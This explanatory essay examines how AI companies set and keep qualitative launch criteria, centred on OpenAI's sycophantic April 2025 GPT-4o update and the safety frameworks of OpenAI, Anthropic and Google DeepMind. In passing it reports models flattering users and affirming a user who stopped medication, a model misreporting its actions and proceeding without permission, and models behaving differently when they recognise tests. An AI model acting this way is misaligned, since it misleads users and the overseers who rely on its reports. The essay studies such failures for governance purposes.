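# Qualitative launch criteria for AI models: how to specify, enforce and audit them

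## What a qualitative launch criterion is, and how one was overruled in April 2025

Companies that build large AI models test each one before release and then decide whether the results are good enough. A company can base that decision on a hard threshold, which is a cut-off for a measured result, chosen in advance. For example, it might promise to hold back any model that gives a dangerous answer to more than two in every thousand test questions. It can also use a qualitative launch criterion, a condition for release that depends on human judgment, with no single measured number deciding it. Examples include a promise to hold back a model whose behaviour troubles the company's own experts, or a promise to wait until safeguards are "adequate", if nobody has defined "adequate" in numbers.

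AI companies make both numerical and qualitative promises, some in the safety frameworks they publish on severe risks and some in blog posts after a failure. When a promise is qualitative, a company in a hurry can decide that its experts' concerns were not serious, and outsiders will struggle to show otherwise. But relying on numbers has also led to failures, and an unusually well-documented one happened at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

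### The GPT-4o update

In spring 2025 ChatGPT ran by default on a model called GPT-4o, which OpenAI revised several times a year. The fullest description of the review behind each revision is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem that the company published on 2 May. It describes four kinds of check:

- Offline evaluations ran the model on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. OpenAI treated the scores as a stand-in for how useful people would find the model.
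- "Vibe checks", the company's informal name for expert spot checks, had in-house model designers spend long sessions with the new version to catch what automated tests miss. These designers knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave, but the company acknowledged that their work also took "judgment and taste".
- Safety evaluations looked mostly for direct harm that a malicious user could do, and also at answers on subjects such as suicide and health. They could block a launch. OpenAI had some tests for hallucination and deception too, but used them more to follow progress than to stop a release.
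- Small A/B tests gave the new version to a few users and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

Engineers built many candidates for the April update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers of one candidate, known inside the company as HH, and those who used it were more likely to come back the next day. The offline evaluations also generally looked good. None of OpenAI's pre-deployment checks measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users and agree with them.

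In the vibe check, by contrast, some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI maintains that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers worried more about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team in charge of the vibe check, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true, if the talk in the channel never became a formal finding. The difference matters a good deal, because managers can discount a vague unease much more easily than a named fault that their own Model Spec tells the model to avoid.

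OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well. The rollout ran from Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April, and complaints began immediately. Asked about a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot said the business idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) records a worse exchange, in which a user described stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT said it was proud of the user for "speaking your truth". On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

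The rollback did not solve the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, soon conceded that "the last couple of" updates had both been too sycophantic. GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when the company withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026 (Silberling, 2026, *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*). The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. HH was live for only a few days, so it can explain at most some of them.

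The expert testers' remark was a red flag, meaning an observation that counts against release even when the measured results look good. OpenAI overrode it by launching anyway. This broke no promise, because OpenAI's process at the time did not make such flags launch-blocking, meaning able to stop a release until someone resolved the concern or openly overrode it. A failed safety evaluation could block a launch, but the testers' concern was only advisory.

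### The pledge of May 2025 and what became of it

The post-mortem called the launch "the wrong call" and announced a new rule. OpenAI would formally treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as blocking concerns and would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. In the central sentence OpenAI commits itself to "blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals", however good the A/B tests and similar numbers may look. (A proxy measurement is a number that stands in for something harder to measure, as a score on a set of leading questions might stand in for sycophancy at large.)

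The pledge would be hardest to keep if the situation of April 2025 recurred, where users like the model and its scores are good but experts are uneasy about it. As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have reported blocking a launch in that situation.

The nearest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it would not release. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, so human unease played some part. But the reasons that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, gave Zeff were largely based on measurements. The model had done poorly on tests of alignment, which probe how closely a model keeps to what people want from it. It was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had and had not taken,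 and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI already had tests for some of this, as its safety overview for the earlier GPT-6 Astra had reported a new suite of alignment evaluations that covered staying within authorised scope. The decision therefore fits the half of the pledge about proxy measurements, and there is still no public case of OpenAI applying the half about qualitative signals.

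Someone still had to judge how much regression was too much. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), which quotes the phrase, gives no figure for the bar. In November the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through its system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. The new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. This seems similar to the dishonesty that contributed to OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1, though the lapses may well have been far milder. An outsider would need both models' scores and the cut-off OpenAI applied to them to know.

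### Why measurement alone does not suffice

Testing can catch a failure only if somebody foresaw it and built a test for it. In April 2025, OpenAI's deployment process had no test for sycophancy, although the risk was already known. A researcher had described it in 2021, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had an evaluation for it by 2022. OpenAI had research under way on emotional reliance, but none of that work had reached the deployment process. A person talking freely with the model can notice odd behavior that nobody has written a test for yet.

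Defenders of metrics can fairly argue that writing a new test after each failure leaves less to judgment, but this holds only for failures already seen. OpenAI did add sycophancy tests after the rollback, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff saw the need for them as the main lesson. But the changes in the April update had each looked beneficial on their own, and OpenAI's early assessment was that they may have made the model sycophantic in combination. Nobody can list all such combinations beforehand. In September 2026, OpenAI made the general point again in a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which says that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

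Newer models can sometimes recognise a test. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a good score is weaker evidence that it will behave well in ordinary use. Expert testers face the same problem, since a model might recognise them too.

The other weakness of measurement is that a number that tracks something valuable tends to stop tracking it once people optimise for the number, an effect known as Goodhart's law. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals in training, the scores that steer which kinds of answer a model learns to give. The company believes that this and the other changes weakened the main signal that had held sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) adds that a training process with several rewards will optimise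 whichever is simplest, and flattery is a simple way to earn a thumbs-up. The A/B test also used thumbs-up ratings, so the update's good result there was poor evidence of anything beyond its ability to earn them.

Choosing the winner from many candidates makes matters worse, even without any such training. Suppose a version's approval rating is the sum of its real helpfulness *h* and its flattery *f*, and that the two vary independently across candidates, each along a bell curve. A version whose rating lies *r* points above average will then, on average, be more helpful than average by

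*r* × var(*h*) / (var(*h*) + var(*f*)).

Flattery accounts for half of the winner's lead if it varies as much as helpfulness, and three quarters if it varies three times as much. In this simple model, a higher rating still tends to mean more helpfulness, but the rating overstates the gain and doesn't show whether flattery has reached a harmful level.

### How judgment bends

The developer Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought OpenAI's biggest miss was letting its evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. That is probably right about this launch, but as a general rule it relies heavily on hindsight. Lambert observes that odd-feeling models are common in AI development and that it can be very hard to identify what is wrong with one. A company that stopped at every "slightly off" might release very little. The April flag is well known because it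 proved correct, but OpenAI has not disclosed how often its testers had felt the same about updates that then caused no trouble. Without that count of false alarms, one correct flag is little evidence of how accurate such flags are.

No rule required OpenAI to follow its metrics in April 2025. People weighed a vague complaint against favorable metrics and decided to launch, so the override was itself a judgment. Any criterion without a number leaves room for this. People who want to ship can sincerely conclude that a concern is real but minor, or that it can wait for the next update.

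There was considerable pressure to reason that way. By April 2025 the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure for the ChatGPT product team, and Georgetown Law cites a Financial Times report from the same month that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. In October, five months after the pledge, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition. He told staff that the newer, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. This doesn't prove that anyone compromised a safety judgment to meet a deadline. Lambert, who talks to the people who train model behaviour at several laboratories, says that they don't think about user retention at all, and he attributes the April launch to a simple mistake. He may be right about the trainers,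 but the final decision was also based on the product team's numbers.

A hard threshold gives some protection here, because the company commits to it before anyone knows which side of it the model will fall on. But the company usually picks the test too, which limits that protection.

### Three tests for a qualitative pledge

A promise to act on judgment has to pass three tests if it is to be worth much.

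The company's May 2025 pledge lists the topics that can block a launch but does not define what counts as a qualitative signal. It does not specify how many testers must object, how strongly, or who decides whether their objections are enough. Two careful readers could disagree about whether another report from testers that a model seemed "slightly off" would have to stop a release.

A pledge to enforce a launch criterion is credible when outsiders have reason to expect the company to keep it even when doing so hurts the company. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks before its planned debut hurt OpenAI, so there is some reason to take its word more seriously than in April 2025. The decision is weaker evidence that OpenAI would stop a launch because of expert unease alone, since the test scores were also a reason to stop. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives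 the company credit for the decision but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it.

A pledge is auditable when an outsider with access to the records could tell whether the company had kept it. Three months after the GPT-4o rollback, Georgetown Law found no way for the public to know whether OpenAI had carried out its promised fixes, and was still asking who had authorised the launch and what threshold the update had needed to meet. Testing the product from outside is of limited help. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT's behaviour in long conversations, tested the same API endpoint twice, two months apart, and found that the behaviour had completely reversed. An auditor would also need the company's own files to learn whether an expert had objected before the launch, and who had heard the objection and gone ahead, because even a perfect test of the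 released model could not reveal this.

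## Reading what AI companies now promise

OpenAI's pledge of May 2025 takes up a few sentences of a blog post. The safety frameworks are longer and more careful, but they cover only severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, finds the same basic structure in each framework. The company describes capabilities that would make a model dangerous, promises to test for them, and promises stronger protections when a model comes close to having them. Some protections guard the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) against theft, and others limit what people can do with the model after its release.

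These capability thresholds sound like measurements, but most are descriptions in words, and somebody has to judge whether a given model fits them. Somebody also has to judge whether the protections are good enough. Seven questions help to show how far a company has really bound itself:

1. What triggers the pledge? A promise about "dangerous" models binds less than one that names the danger.
2. On what evidence does the company decide?
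3. Who judges whether the model meets the condition?
4. What follows, and by when?
5. Who can override the judgment?
6. How can the company change the rule? A rule that its author can rewrite a week before it bites is a weak promise.
7. What does the company publish? Outsiders cannot check a decision if they never learn that anyone made it.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

In autumn 2026, OpenAI was still applying the edition of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dated 15 April 2025, nine days before the GPT-4o update began to reach users. The framework could not have stopped that update, because it concerns "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks three capabilities that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Sycophancy is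 outside its scope, and OpenAI removed persuasion from it in the same revision.

OpenAI describes two levels for each tracked capability, High and Critical. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it can give "meaningful" help to a novice trying to create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention. These triggers are fairly concrete, although experts could still disagree about how much help is meaningful.

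The evidence starts with automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI fixes in advance as a sign that a model may have reached the level. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, can also ask for a "deep dive" by expert testers or outside evaluators. The determination "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so the indicative threshold is not a hard one. That discretion would let the company explain away a bad score, but it can also favour caution. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra.

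Once a model is High, OpenAI promises not to release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This is the framework's main qualitative launch criterion, and OpenAI never defines "sufficiently", though it does describe a method. Staff list the ways the harm could come about, match safeguards to each, and choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what score it should reach. The results go into a Safeguards Report, with an assessment of the remaining risk. An appendix suggests measures, such as the time taken to patch a newly discovered jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse), but OpenAI says these examples are not a definitive checklist. The judgment may well rest on numbers, but OpenAI chooses them for each deployment, and no rule sets how they combine to determine what is "sufficient".

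SAG makes that assessment, but it can only recommend. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes the final decision. Leadership appoints SAG's members and chair, can decide without SAG's participation, and its powers include "accepting any residual risks". A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board may reverse it.

This seems to conflict with the promise about safeguards. High models "must" have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk, yet the chief executive may accept whatever risk is left. OpenAI could answer that the chief executive may accept only a risk that is already small enough. The text is unclear on this point, so if SAG found the safeguards insufficient and the chief executive launched anyway, careful readers could disagree about whether OpenAI had broken its promise.

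The framework contains no deadlines, which matters more after a model is released than before. Before release, the model stays unavailable while people deliberate, and the company bears the cost of the delay. After release, if OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it promises to validate the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient, but it could take a day or a year to do so.

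For major launches, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results for each tracked capability and its reasoning for the decision, with any redactions it thinks necessary. It does not promise to publish the recommendation of SAG, its own safety committee. Employees may ask for a summary of that recommendation, within limits, but the public could read OpenAI's full reasoning for a launch without learning that SAG had advised against it.

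### The missing rule for Critical models

The framework is strictest about Critical capabilities, which require OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. No such standard existed in April 2025. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the AI Lab Watch site, objected that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to the most dangerous models. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capabilities.

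On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework because models were reaching thresholds it had mostly devised in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first Critical model and described stronger safeguards for its release, but still linked to the framework of April 2025. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said the company was "working on a framework" to codify newer practices. As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite.

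OpenAI probably did not break the rule as written. It paused part of its training in August, and the rule allows development to resume once OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards. The rule does not require OpenAI to specify them in the framework itself or to get anyone else's agreement. But a reader in July could not have found out what a Critical model would have to satisfy. OpenAI set out the standard while preparing to release the model that had to meet it, which gives up the main advantage of fixing a rule in advance.

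OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, is firmer on some points. It explains how the company meets its obligations under Californian and European law, though how far the law constrains such wording is already in dispute in California. It sets a much lower threshold for serious harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Before accepting a risk, OpenAI must write down its justification and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might stop holding. It must also publish material changes to the document, with reasons, within 30 days, so a changed rule can operate for up to 30 days before outsiders see it. The central decision again depends on "holistic judgment" and on safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk.

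### What happens when a competitor is less careful

Under a clause on "marginal risk", OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly admit the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

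There is a reasonable argument for this. If criminals can already get the same help from an unprotected model, keeping a protected one off the market prevents little harm. But the worse the rival behaves, the easier it is to satisfy the condition about overall risk. Suppose that a rival's release creates a 4% chance of a catastrophe, and that a less protected OpenAI model would raise it to 4.1%. OpenAI could call the extra tenth of a point small, and so could each company that followed. The promise to stay above the rival does set a minimum level of protection, but that minimum depends on the least careful company.

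OpenAI's duty to admit the change publicly is the best safeguard in the marginal-risk clause, but another passage may weaken it. In its ordinary assessment of whether safeguards are sufficient, SAG also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models and their protections. A careless competitor can therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI invoking the clause or announcing anything.

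Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar escape clause. A footnote allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind goes further in the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025. It describes some of the protections as recommendations to the whole industry and openly warns that its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them too, so they are hardly commitments by Google DeepMind itself.

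### Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, contained the best-known pledge of this kind. The company defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and attached security and deployment measures to each. It pledged to pause training if its models grew more capable faster than it could put the matching measures in place. The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that elects some of the company's directors.

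Anthropic (2026) keeps a log of the policy's revisions on its website. When it released version 2.0 in October 2024, the company admitted that it had missed some of its own requirements in the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. Anthropic judged that none of this had endangered anyone, and concluded that it needed more flexibility and a better way of tracking compliance. It extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

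Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 14 May 2025. Anthropic called it a minor revision. It changed only a footnote, which now excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that the ASL-3 security standard had to withstand. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard. Anthropic may have had good reasons for narrowing the standard, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company is correcting an unrealistic requirement or weakening one it is about to have to meet.

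Anthropic completely rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, and removed the general commitment to pause when safeguards were not ready. In its place, Anthropic promised to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated safety goals and regular risk reports on its models. The policy also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept a much narrower commitment to delay development if it believed both that it was clearly ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. A company in a close race would seldom meet both conditions.

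Some readers wondered whether the new policy still allowed Anthropic to pause. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remained "free to take measures such as pausing" even when the policy did not require it, a freedom every company already has. In 2023, outsiders could have accused Anthropic of breaking a promise if it did not pause, but after February 2026 they could do so only in the narrow case where it was ahead of its competitors.

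The later revisions did add some outside scrutiny. Since version 3.2, in April, the Trust can request an external review of a risk report and must approve the choice of reviewers. Some of the roadmap goals are also precise. One was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed this in October 2026, and preserves the original wording so that readers can compare. An auditor could check a goal like that, but missing it would not have stopped a launch.

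Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected, and it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Governments had been slow to act, and a single company probably could not implement some of the protections planned for the most capable models. Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe.

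Critics reply that Anthropic knew in 2023 that it would have rivals, and that a commitment to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic dropped the commitment as its models approached the thresholds that might have triggered it, after employees, customers and policymakers had had more than two years to rely on it. In its defence, the policy had always let the company make amendments itself, and Anthropic announced this one openly. It therefore followed its published rules, though it may have broken faith with people who took the pledge as permanent.

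Anthropic's chief executive still rejects a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes AI can be built safely, and adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This criterion is purely qualitative, because its trigger is a change in the company's beliefs. Amodei does not say what evidence would change those beliefs or whose beliefs would count. In the same essay he proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, audits and limits on the pace of development, which suggests that he doesn't want the public to depend on such assurances.

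### The three frameworks side by side

Google DeepMind's framework resembles OpenAI's more than Anthropic's. It describes Critical Capability Levels in words and sets alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches one. Once a model reaches one, the company can release it only after an internal governance body finds the safety case adequate. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.) Release therefore depends on how that body interprets "adequate", just as it depends at OpenAI on how "sufficiently" is interpreted.

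| Question | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (version 3, from February 2026) | Google DeepMind (version 3, September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | High or Critical capability in three areas | Capability thresholds in words; risk reports fall due regularly in any case | Critical Capability Levels, with earlier alert thresholds |
| Evidence | Tests with preset indicative scores, then holistic judgment | Tests and argument, set out in a risk report | Tests, then a safety case |
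| Judge | Safety Advisory Group recommends | The company; its Trust can request outside review | Internal governance bodies |
| What follows, and when | No release until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk; no deadline | Publication; delay only if the company is ahead and the risk is significant | No release until the safety case is adequate; no deadline |
| Override | Chief executive or designee; the board may reverse | No general bar on release to override | No separate procedure; the governance bodies decide |
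| Changing the rule | Leadership decides; a rival's conduct can lower requirements | The company decides and logs each change; three revisions by the end of May 2026 | The company decides; adoption may depend on rivals |
| Publication | Tests, results and reasons, with redactions; not the committee's advice | Risk reports, roadmap and revision log | Aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks |

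All three companies describe the conditions that trigger action in more detail than the action itself, and none gives outsiders the power to stop a release. Anthropic promises the least about withholding models and the most about explaining its decisions. Whether that is worse than the older promises depends on how much one believed them.

### How outside graders score the frameworks

Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues (2025), of the French nonprofit SaferAI, graded the frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, grouped into risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, with Anthropic's the highest. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so nearly half of what the graders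 wanted was missing from all twelve frameworks. Hardly any company had set a numerical limit on the risk it would tolerate or named the capabilities at which it would pause development.

The percentages need careful interpretation. The graders consider a quantitative risk tolerance part of good risk management, so a framework built on expert judgment loses marks however well it specifies that judgment. They also graded the companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct, and they graded the version of Anthropic's framework that still contained the pause commitment.

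In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) looked only at OpenAI and reached the conclusion stated in the title. They drew on affordance theory, which studies what an object lets people do and what it pushes them towards. They classified each provision by whether it demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or merely allows an action, and compared the framework's coverage with a large public catalogue of AI risks. They found that the framework requests evaluation of only a small minority of those risks and allows the chief executive to deploy models with very dangerous capabilities.

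The framework's text largely supports them, because leadership has the final say on every safeguard in it. But "does not guarantee" would be true of almost any voluntary policy, since a company that can amend its policy can always release itself from it. The finding is therefore more informative about self-regulation than about how OpenAI compares with its competitors. OpenAI has come close to conceding the general point. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, writes that AI laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks", and asks Congress for mandatory rules.

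### Are fixed thresholds really so hard to define?

The companies' main defence is that they tried to write firmer rules but the science was not advanced enough. Anthropic's record offers some support for this. Its 2023 policy called for a safety buffer, so that its tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous, even if the company scaled up sixfold in the meantime. A year later, Anthropic reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish such a margin. It said it could not predict the margin confidently with its existing techniques and had relied on observation and rough estimates instead.

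A harder case came in February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite. The policy then in force required Anthropic to produce a formal argument about misalignment once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not, but admitted that ruling this out now took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Because it did not want to rely on those assessments alone, it still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. This seems a sensible way to handle a doubtful threshold, since the safeguard applied whether or not the company had classified the model correctly. OpenAI reports that it similarly treats a model as above a threshold when it cannot rule that out.

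The difficulty is real, but it doesn't show that companies should have more discretion. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, starts from much the same premise, but on his view an ambiguous threshold is a reason to slow down sooner. He argues that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so safety cases will rest on "unprincipled judgements" made under heavy pressure to continue, and dangerous models will be released with a stamp of approval. He compares waiting for a safety case to fail with driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge.

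The disagreement is partly about whether it is worse to stop too early or too late. A company that stops too early loses revenue and perhaps its lead, and it notices at once. If it stops too late, others bear much of the harm. Companies left to interpret vague thresholds by themselves will therefore probably lean at least a little towards stopping too late.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

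Late in 2026 OpenAI proposed that the leading laboratories adopt common limits, which would ease the fear of losing ground to a less careful rival. The fullest statement is *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and OpenAI published on 30 November. It presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and "to place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". It proposes that these limits should evolve, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

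The suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Suppose that a test text has *N* pieces, and that the model gave probability *p*₁ to the piece that actually came first, *p*₂ to the next, and so on. Then

log-perplexity = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *N*, where *n* = *N*.

Lower scores are better. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for the measure a week earlier and published scores for the company's own models. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki associates scores below 0.8 with the arrival of transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity, and one recent model reached about 0.76. If the scores use natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model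 gave to the correct next piece of text rose from about 37% with GPT-3.5 to about 47% with that recent model. Because this seemingly modest change accompanied a very large change in what the models could do, it would matter a great deal exactly where a threshold was set.

OpenAI's proposal still leaves most of the seven questions unanswered. The trigger would be a perplexity score used alongside other tests, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not set the first cut-off. OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but does not specify what evidence would pass. It also has not settled who would review that evidence or who could require a pause, so there is no judge yet to override. The consequence is clearer, since a developer that could not show adequate safeguards would not proceed. The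 limits would change as confidence in safety improves and as people's own capabilities grow, but there is no agreed way yet to measure either. OpenAI has already taken a useful step on publication by releasing its scores. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits".

That criticism is fair to the text as written, but a bit harsh on the idea. The proposal uses a perplexity threshold to decide when a review is due and leaves the judgment to people. A company could no longer avoid an awkward review by deciding that its model was not dangerous enough to need one, the kind of decision Anthropic found so hard with Opus 4.6. All the laboratories would have to measure perplexity on the same text and keep that text out of their training data. A more basic problem, which they would also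 have to address, is that reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without making it any better at predicting text. Much recent progress has come from this method, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. A laboratory could therefore build a model that ought to be reviewed without crossing the perplexity threshold.

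## Writing the criterion before the results are in

OpenAI worked out the requirements for releasing a Critical model only while it was preparing to release one. Many drug companies set their criteria earlier, because after years of work on a compound people can find something encouraging in almost any disappointing trial. Before a trial starts, these companies decide which results would justify continuing with the drug. They call these go/no-go criteria, and the better ones also specify which results will need debate.

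### Two reference values and a zone for discussion

The criteria often start from a target product profile, a table describing the drug the company hopes to develop. *Decision Making in Early Clinical Development* (Frewer, 2018) shows one that AstraZeneca's statisticians might use for a cancer drug. Standard care keeps the disease from getting worse for a median of 10 months. The new drug must achieve at least 12 months, and the company hopes for 14.6. The entries for overall survival are qualitative, with "no detriment" as the minimum and "positive trend" as the hope.

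People also have to agree on how they will use the profile. *Risk in CNS drug discovery* advises companies to settle, before each decision, who will make it, who will only be consulted, and whether the group needs a consensus. It also recommends working through possible results ahead of time.

Lalonde, Kowalski and colleagues (2007), in *Model‐based Drug Development*, introduced the idea of judging a trial against two reference values, and AstraZeneca built its own rule on it. Suppose that a drug improves a symptom score, and that the company regards 2 points as the minimum worthwhile effect and 5 points as the target. The trial produces an estimate of the effect and a standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to have moved that estimate from the truth. If the plausible values of the true effect form a bell curve around the estimate, then

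20th percentile = estimate − 0.84 × standard error

90th percentile = estimate + 1.28 × standard error.

There is an 80% chance that the true effect is above the 20th percentile and a 10% chance that it is above the 90th. The company goes ahead if the 20th percentile is above the minimum of 2 and the 90th is above the target of 5. It stops if the 90th percentile is 5 or lower. If the 90th percentile is above 5 but the 20th is 2 or lower, people discuss what to do.

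| Estimate | Standard error | 20th percentile | 90th percentile | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.74 | 5.92 | Go |
| 3 | 2 | 1.32 | 5.56 | Discuss |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.24 | 4.42 | Stop |

The first drug gets a "go" even though its estimate is below the target of 5, because it very probably beats the minimum and might still reach the target. The third does not, although it has about a 63% chance of beating the minimum and an enthusiastic team could easily argue for continuing. Its chance of reaching the target is only about 5%, which the company had decided beforehand was too low.

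The rule also determines how often a result leads to discussion. With a standard error of 2, any estimate between about 2.4 and 3.7 does so. With a standard error of 1.5, the range shrinks to between 3.1 and 3.3, and below about 1.4 it disappears. AstraZeneca calculates the chance of a discussion before it chooses the size of a trial. In Frewer's cancer example, a drug that truly met the target would have a 67% chance of a go, a 23% chance of a discussion and a 10% chance of a stop. For a drug that only just met the minimum, the chances would be 20%, 30% and 50%. A smaller trial would have raised that drug's chance of a discussion to 37%, above AstraZeneca's limit of 30%. None of the AI companies' frameworks limits how often a decision may fall back on "holistic judgment". Such a limit would be a good idea, although it would be hard to calculate for them.

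A governance body approves the criteria when it agrees to fund the study. If the result falls in the middle zone, the team can look at a secondary measure or at data on a competitor's similar drug. Frewer adds that the company may drop such compounds when resources are scarce, and may take "a differing view" if few others are progressing. That is sensible for a company investing its own money, but it would be a bad rule for releasing an AI model, because having few other releases planned is no evidence that a model is safe.

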